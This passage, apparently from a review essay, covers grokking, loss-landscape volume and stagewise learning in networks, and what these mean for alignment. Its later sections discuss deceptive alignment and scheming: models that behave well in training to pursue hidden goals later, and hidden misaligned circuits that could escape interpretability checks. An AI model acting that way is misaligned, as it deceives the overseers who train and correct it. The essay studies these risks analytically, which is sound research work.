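U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²),

where the brackets are averages over the 50. If there is a common threshold, the curves of U for different p should cross at nearly the same training fraction. In a first set of 13 primes, they crossed near 0.39. In a finer set of six primes from 149 to 397, they crossed near 0.418 and closer together. The variation between networks also peaked higher at larger p, and a power law fitted these peaks much better than a curve that levels off. The difference in AIC, a score for comparing models, was 16.8, where 10 already counts as strong evidence.

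Bi and colleagues list results that would have refuted their claim, including crossings that drift with p and peaks that stop growing. They found none of these results, but they compared the power law with only one simple alternative. They also trained every network for at most 40,000 steps with batches of 512. At a training fraction of 0.4, that is about 2,300 passes through the data for p = 149 but only 325 for p = 397. Some of the larger networks may have needed more time, which could affect the threshold.

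They couldn't determine whether the transition is first-order. At the largest sizes, U became clearly negative, which happens, for example, if fewer than a third of the networks have a high m and the rest are near zero. But the values of m didn't form two separate groups, as they should if two states coexisted. Even evidence of a first-order transition would show only where the networks end up. The three-part rule also has a sharp threshold in the amount of data, and no network crosses a barrier to reach either side of it.

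### Polygons in a plane

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares the order of solutions a Bayesian learner prefers with the order SGD follows. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The network in this study compresses six features, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and then reconstructs them. It represents each feature as an arrow in a plane, and good solutions arrange the arrows as regular polygons.

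Three solutions matter most here. The pentagon represents five features and ignores the sixth. A variant adds a constant output of 1/12 for the sixth feature, which is its average value. The hexagon represents all six:

| Solution | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with constant | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The free-energy formula predicts that a Bayesian learner switches from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 training examples. In samples from the posterior, the switch happened between 600 and 700 examples. This is good evidence that the LLC can predict which solution a Bayesian learner prefers, even at moderate sample sizes.

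Chen and colleagues trained networks with SGD on 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon, but never saw a run move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They started many runs near a square so that training would pass through several solutions. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the values the theory gives for known polygons, and the estimated LLC rose at each drop. One common route went from squares to the pentagon and then to the pentagon with a constant.

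The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon with a constant and the same LLC, so the leading terms of the free energy favour the hexagon for any amount of data. SGD still moved to the pentagon with a constant. Chen and colleagues suggest that distance or a high barrier could prevent the step to the hexagon, or that the step could be possible but very rare. The loss is also completely flat in part of the region around the pentagon. If the sixth arrow is short and its bias is negative enough, the network never outputs the sixth feature. Small changes to the arrow then don't affect the loss, so gradient descent has no slope to follow toward the hexagon.

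They propose that every transition in training has a corresponding Bayesian one, though the reverse need not hold. A transition that lowered both the loss and the LLC would count against this hypothesis, because a Bayesian switch caused by more data normally lowers the loss but raises the LLC. They found no such transition, but their analysis was inconclusive for two of those they observed. Even if the hypothesis is right, we could use the free energy to tell which steps are possible, but not which of them SGD takes.

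### Transformers that change strategy

Language models also learn in stages. The 2026 paper *Position*, which argues for a science of training dynamics, describes evidence that these models' predictions first follow the overall frequency of words and that a circuit for pairs of adjacent words forms early. It suggests this may be because networks first learn whatever occurs most often in the data. In the two-pattern example, this would mean that common statistics have larger targets sₖ and so grow faster.

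Induction heads, which continue repeated text, form later and abruptly. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the heads appear at the same time as a sharp improvement in how well models use earlier text. When they changed the architecture to give models direct information about the previous symbol, the improvement came earlier in two-layer models and also appeared in one-layer models, which normally lack it. This supports the view that the delay comes from two parts that need each other. But the new architecture also changed the landscape, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of volume.

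Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the estimated LLC in a small two-layer language model. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off. These stages matched changes in what the model had learned, from word pairs to longer phrases and then to the parts of the induction circuit. The LLC mostly rose as the loss fell, as it did for the polygons. In a second transformer, which learned linear regression from examples in its input, the LLC fell during some later stages while the loss changed little. The LLC helps to locate changes inside a network, but these curves don't show that it determined the order of the stages, because the researchers measured it along paths that training had already taken.

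A network can also lose a strategy it has learned. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to label an image after seeing a sequence of other images with their labels. A network can do this by copying the label from a matching example in the sequence (in-context learning) or by storing the labels in its weights. The networks often learned to use the context first, then lost this ability while the training loss kept falling. The falling loss gives no sign of a barrier, although training noise could hide small rises.

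This sequence is hard to explain by volume alone, because the landscape stays the same throughout. If in-context learning has a lower LLC and the later strategy has a lower loss, the balance could shift toward the later strategy as training continues. That would explain why the later strategy replaces in-context learning, but not how the network gets from one to the other.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal workings of such networks. The networks eventually settled on a hybrid strategy, which uses labels stored in the weights but works only if the right label also appears in the context. The hybrid competed with in-context learning, but the two shared parts of their circuits. In this setup, in-context learning emerged quickly only because the slower hybrid was developing at the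 same time and formed parts that in-context learning could use.

The shared parts explain the order in which the strategies appear better than relative volume does, because they account for why a strategy that doesn't last can still appear first. The researchers used a small mathematical model of the interaction to find a setup in which in-context learning persisted. Volume might still help explain which strategy lasts, but testing that would require measuring it for both strategies.

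### Clock or Pizza

Most of these cases compare a worse solution with a better one. The Clock and Pizza networks of Zhong and colleagues are a more direct test of what decides the algorithm, because both kinds generalise. Zhong and colleagues also varied the architecture gradually, from attention that gave equal weight to both input numbers to ordinary attention, where the weights depend on the inputs. Networks near the equal-weight end tended to learn the Pizza, and those near the ordinary-attention end tended to learn the Clock.

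The reason is probably that different operations are easy for each network. Ordinary attention provides the multiplication that the Clock needs, while equal attention only averages the inputs, which produces the midpoint that the Pizza uses. On the partial-circuit view, each architecture gives one algorithm a head start by supplying part of it. But the shift also fits the volume account, because each architecture may have more parameter settings that implement the algorithm it makes easy.

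Changing only the random initial weights leaves the loss landscape exactly the same, which makes it easier to separate the landscape's effect on the learned algorithm from other effects. Zhong and colleagues report that small changes in initialisation can lead to different algorithms, and that some networks run several at once. A measure of the landscape alone therefore can't predict which algorithm one of these runs will learn. At most, it could predict how often each algorithm appears across many runs.

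## What the dispute means for large language models and alignment

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend. *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* uses the evidence on grokking to warn about alignment. If basin size decided what a network learns, developers might be able to give an aligned algorithm a much larger basin than any alternative. Training would then probably reach that basin and stay in it, even if a misaligned algorithm could achieve a lower loss. Developers could also check what the network had learned with interpretability tools, which reconstruct a network's computation from its internals.

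The post argues that both plans could fail. A misaligned algorithm that performs better might grow while the aligned one still produces nearly all the outputs, and the tools might not distinguish the misaligned algorithm's early stages from noise. For example, 2% of the activity of a neuron that seems to tell cats from dogs could be part of planning to kill someone. The post calls this speculative. It adds the scenario to an older worry, the "sharp left turn", in which an algorithm's abilities extend to new situations but its alignment doesn't. In the post's scenario, the algorithm that takes over was never aligned.

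### How much of the warning grokking supports

The best-supported premise is that a network can build one algorithm while another determines its answers. The modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues relied increasingly on the rule for addition for 8,000 epochs, while its training and test loss hardly changed.

The new algorithm must also be able to replace the old one, which isn't guaranteed. Entropy measurements on small transformers showed no barrier between memorising and general solutions, and a network can move between a table and a two-part rule without changing its loss. But with weight decay, a three-part rule shrinks to nothing if it starts too weak.

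The evidence that a wide basin can't keep a network from leaving is weaker. Weight decay can move a network into a sharper region, as it does in the model with a table and a rule. But the total volume of general solutions predicted where long training runs ended on three arithmetic tasks. An aligned algorithm might therefore still have an advantage if far more parameter settings implement it than implement the alternatives.

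How much that advantage could protect the aligned algorithm depends on how much better the misaligned one performs. Suppose training samples from the Bayesian posterior with 10¹² examples, and the misaligned algorithm's average loss is 0.001 lower. That difference lowers its free energy by a billion. The aligned algorithm's basin would have to be 1% wider in each of about 100 billion directions to compensate through width alone. If the difference in loss were only a millionth, 100 million directions would be enough, and a large language model has more parameters than that. These numbers are only illustrative, because pieces of text aren't independent examples and training isn't exact sampling. But they suggest that width could protect against a misaligned algorithm that performs slightly better, though not against one that performs much better.

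Grokking provides no evidence that a misaligned algorithm would perform better in training than an aligned one. In modular addition, the network ended up with the algorithm the researchers wanted. If an aligned algorithm has the lowest loss and needs the smallest weight norm, it could grow in the same hidden way and replace a misaligned shortcut.

### What a hidden algorithm needs in order to grow

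For a network to learn an algorithm it could run, either the loss gradient has to strengthen that algorithm, or the algorithm has to give the same answers as another with a smaller weight norm, so that weight decay favours it. A misaligned algorithm would therefore have to improve the network's predictions while it was still too weak to determine them.

This seems hard for something as complicated as an agent with its own plans. Networks need much more data to start learning rules with more parts, and an agent needs knowledge of the world, an ability to plan and a goal. But each of these may be useful on its own. Hubinger describes how this could happen in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training in order to get through it and pursue other goals later.

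Hubinger argues that early in training, a model learns proxies, which are goals that roughly match the intended one. It also learns about machine learning and its own situation because this helps it predict text or carry out tasks. Gradient descent then only has to turn a proxy for the current task into a long-term goal. A model with such a goal would have a reason to use everything it has learned about what its developers want, so its training performance would improve immediately.

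On this account, most of the necessary circuits would also grow in an aligned model, so finding a circuit for planning, or one that represents the training process, wouldn't show which kind of model was developing. It would be even harder to learn what the model's goal is by studying how the goal develops. Hubinger says that once the model complies with training for the sake of any long-term goal, different goals give the same training performance, so the gradient no longer changes the goal except through regularisation.

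Weight decay wouldn't necessarily prevent this. It removes circuits that contribute nothing, but Hubinger argues that a deceptive model needn't store more in its weights than an aligned one. Each time it runs, the deceptive model can work out what its developers want, which takes more computation but not necessarily more parameters. This is an argument about what gradient descent might do, and the grokking experiments don't test whether the final step from a proxy to a long-term goal is as small as Hubinger suggests.

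### Differences between addition tables and pretraining

In pretraining, language models usually learn to predict many more pieces of text than they have parameters, whereas the modular addition network had about 59 parameters for every training pair. The LessWrong post notes this difference and leaves open whether its conclusion carries over to language models. The comparison depends partly on what we count, since the addition task imposes more equations than the network has parameters.

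The number of repetitions may matter more. The addition network trained on the same pairs 40,000 times, enough for a lookup table to bring the training loss close to zero. Language models train on much of their text only once or a few times. When every batch contains new text, the training loss is effectively a test loss, so a general circuit that improves predictions lowers it immediately. That leaves no gap between training and test performance for a general algorithm to close later.

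Hidden progress can still happen with fresh data, however. The parity networks of Barak and colleagues mostly saw new examples at every step, yet their weights moved toward the solution long before the error fell. When examples repeat, as in grokking experiments, a memorised table can hide a developing rule, but a circuit can also go unnoticed because it is too weak to affect the answers.

Direct evidence from language models is limited. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers see grokking almost exclusively in closed domains such as modular arithmetic. They add that general-purpose language models have shown conceptually similar behaviour, but that studies haven't yet shown that the quantitative results transfer directly to large-scale pretraining. So we can't use a critical dataset size or a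 delay measured on addition tables to predict when a language model will change algorithms.

Barez and colleagues describe two results that come closer. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that attention heads in a language model began to follow grammatical structure before the model improved on a grammar test, and that suppressing this structure delayed the improvement. Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found that circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before the model's factual knowledge improved rapidly. But the grammatical structure appeared during a sharp drop in the training loss, so its growth was visible in the loss. Neither result involves a misaligned algorithm, or a competing algorithm that replaces a working one unnoticed.

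### Two-step questions

Researchers have also studied grokking on tasks closer to language than modular addition. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, trained transformers to combine facts. A model may have learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, but still fail to give the year Barack's wife was born. Michelle is the "bridge" that connects the two facts.

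The researchers' invented world had 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. The transformers learned every fact separately but were trained to combine only 95% of them. The test questions involved the other 5%. The researchers used the logit lens, which reads the middle layers as if they were the output, to check whether the bridge appeared there.

The networks learned the training answers by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, the right bridge began to appear reliably for the test questions, but the answers to those questions stabilised only after a million steps. Part of the necessary computation was therefore readable long before the networks could use it to answer correctly.

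He and colleagues then gave other networks practice in using the remaining facts in both the first and second step of a question. Within 300,000 training steps, every correct answer to a test question went through the right bridge, as in the networks that had grokked. They conclude that the networks that grokked had already learned the path for the facts they practised combining, and that long training gradually connected the remaining facts to it. On this interpretation, grokking didn't create a new way of reasoning, and the late improvement isn't an example of a hidden rival replacing an established algorithm. However, the test only checks whether the bridge is readable, so it could miss differences in how the networks find or use it.

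In another experiment, the networks practised using the remaining facts only in the second step. Test accuracy rose late, so the curve looked like grokking, but the networks weren't correctly recovering the bridge to reach their answers. The researchers call this "fake grokking". When taught 2,000 new facts, these networks memorised them but didn't learn to combine them. Networks that used the bridge could often use a new fact in the first step, but failed when they needed it in the second.

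Fake grokking supports part of the alignment warning, because two networks with similar test curves can compute their answers differently and respond differently to new facts. But the study doesn't show what happens in ordinary language models, because its data were synthetic and its transformers reused the same weights across layers. He and colleagues say that standard transformers, whose layers have separate weights, seem unable to learn this kind of reasoning even after long training, so the findings may not apply to them.

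### Finding an algorithm before it takes over

The post may be too pessimistic about interpretability tools. Progress measures revealed the modular addition circuit thousands of epochs before test accuracy rose, and the logit lens revealed the bridge before the answers were right. In both cases, though, the researchers knew what to look for, whereas a developer searching for an unknown misaligned algorithm has no finished version to compare with the early one.

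Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all evidence for early warning signs is retrospective, including work that uses changes in the LLC to find developmental stages. To show that such signals work as warnings, researchers would have to use them to predict a change before observing it.

Some methods need less knowledge of the final circuit. According to Barez and colleagues, one called POLCA groups training examples whose losses change together, and it has revealed concepts that a model learned abruptly even though the total loss didn't change abruptly. It could help find an ability that affects only a few examples, but it would be less useful for a circuit that hasn't yet noticeably changed the loss on any example.

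Developers can also monitor known traits during fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. Researchers have identified directions in a model's internal activity, called persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as malice or a tendency to flatter. Shifts along these directions during fine-tuning correlate strongly with changes in the model's behaviour. However, a model with an unfamiliar goal might not shift along any of the chosen directions.

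If partly built circuits steer training, another option is to control what the gradient strengthens. O'Brien and colleagues (2026), whose work Barez and colleagues describe, removed material related to biological hazards from the training text of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models didn't acquire the targeted knowledge, and it was difficult to add later through fine-tuning. Gradient routing restricts which parameters can learn from chosen data so that developers can later switch off that part of the network. Both methods are easier to apply to a specific body of knowledge than to planning, which a model also needs for useful tasks.

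### Does the path matter?

Before the evidence on hidden circuits appeared, researchers were using similar ideas to ask whether training would produce deceptive models. An aligned model and a deceptive one can behave identically in training, so the training loss doesn't determine which one training produces. On one view Hubinger describes, high path dependence, different training runs can reach very different models, depending on which structures form first and how much each step improves performance. The alternative he considers is low path dependence, where similar training processes all reach essentially the same simple solution.

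Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence is that copies of BERT generalised differently after fine-tuning on the same data. His evidence for low path dependence is grokking, since the network eventually reaches the exact algorithm whatever it does beforehand, and the work of Mingard and colleagues on training as sampling. He leans slightly toward low path dependence but considers both views plausible.

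Later findings make grokking more ambiguous evidence about path dependence. Hubinger describes the network as learning "a bunch of random stuff" before it finds the solution, but Nanda and colleagues found that it was steadily building the rule. All five of their networks learned to add on circles, which fits low path dependence, but the networks used different frequencies. Small changes in initialisation can also determine whether training produces a Clock or a Pizza network. The path of training can therefore affect which rule a network learns even when it doesn't affect whether the network learns one.

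According to *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the Alignment Forum, developers can learn about the final model from a safety check halfway through training if early structures persist. If later changes wipe those structures out, the check can become worthless. In the post's example, a component that forms late destroys safety properties that had looked stable. The post suggests that a general reasoning circuit could do this if it handled more cases per parameter than the circuits it replaced, much as an efficient rule replaces a lookup table.

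This choice is complicated by the possibility that a new circuit may grow for a long time before it affects the model's behaviour. If that circuit replaced the old one late in training, earlier checks of behaviour would no longer be valid, but an earlier check of the model's internals could still predict the change. Hubinger allows for such a case, in which similar training runs reach the same outcome and the early model can be used to predict it.

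The evidence from language models is mixed. A commenter on the forum post noted that induction heads form at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes. According to Barez and colleagues, Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) found that abilities usually emerge at similar stages in different runs, although some runs differ substantially. Another commenter suggested that some training processes are path dependent and others aren't, which seems more likely than a single answer for all networks. If so, developers would have to test how reliable early checks are for their own training process.

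### Counting schemers and counting parameter settings

Basin size also enters the debate about alignment through counting arguments. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith considers schemers, models that pretend to be aligned while pursuing hidden goals. He describes an argument that many different long-term goals could lead a model to scheme, while a model that doesn't scheme needs a more specific goal to score well. On this argument, there are "more" possible schemers, so training should select one, other things being equal. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, which is that there are enough ways to become a schemer that we should take the possibility seriously unless we know why training would avoid it.

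In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that, by the same reasoning, neural networks shouldn't generalise. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training examples. Almost all of them give wrong answers for other pairs, yet the network generalised.

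This is a strong objection to counting functions, but basin volume measures parameter settings instead. Commenters on the essay point out that counting settings can predict generalisation, as the volume hypothesis does, because simpler functions correspond to more settings. The failure of the function-counting argument therefore doesn't show that counting settings would favour aligned models.

Such a count might still favour schemers. One commenter imagines a model with a component that specifies its goal. If almost any goal leads the model to behave well in training, that component can take almost any value, so many parameter settings produce schemers. Belrose and Pope instead expect networks to learn a collection of habits that depend on context, and they regard a goal as a way of describing the resulting behaviour. If they are right, there is no separate goal component whose values we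 could count. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses a geometric puzzle, Bertrand's paradox, to show why any count needs a stated measure. The probability that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that fits inside depends on how we choose the line. It is 1/3 if we choose the line's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The essay's author concedes in the comments that counting arguments provide some evidence, but thinks they should carry less weight the further they are from how developers train a system.

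For neural networks, the initialisation distribution provides a natural way to measure volume in parameter space. But measuring the volume of schemers would require a way to recognise them, and volume measurements are already very slow for a single small transformer. Even a correct measurement wouldn't establish what training finds, because volume alone doesn't predict where a training run of limited length will end.

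The warning about hidden algorithms would hold even if there were only one misaligned algorithm, as long as the gradient kept strengthening it. Refuting the counting argument, which depends on schemers being numerous, therefore doesn't refute the warning.
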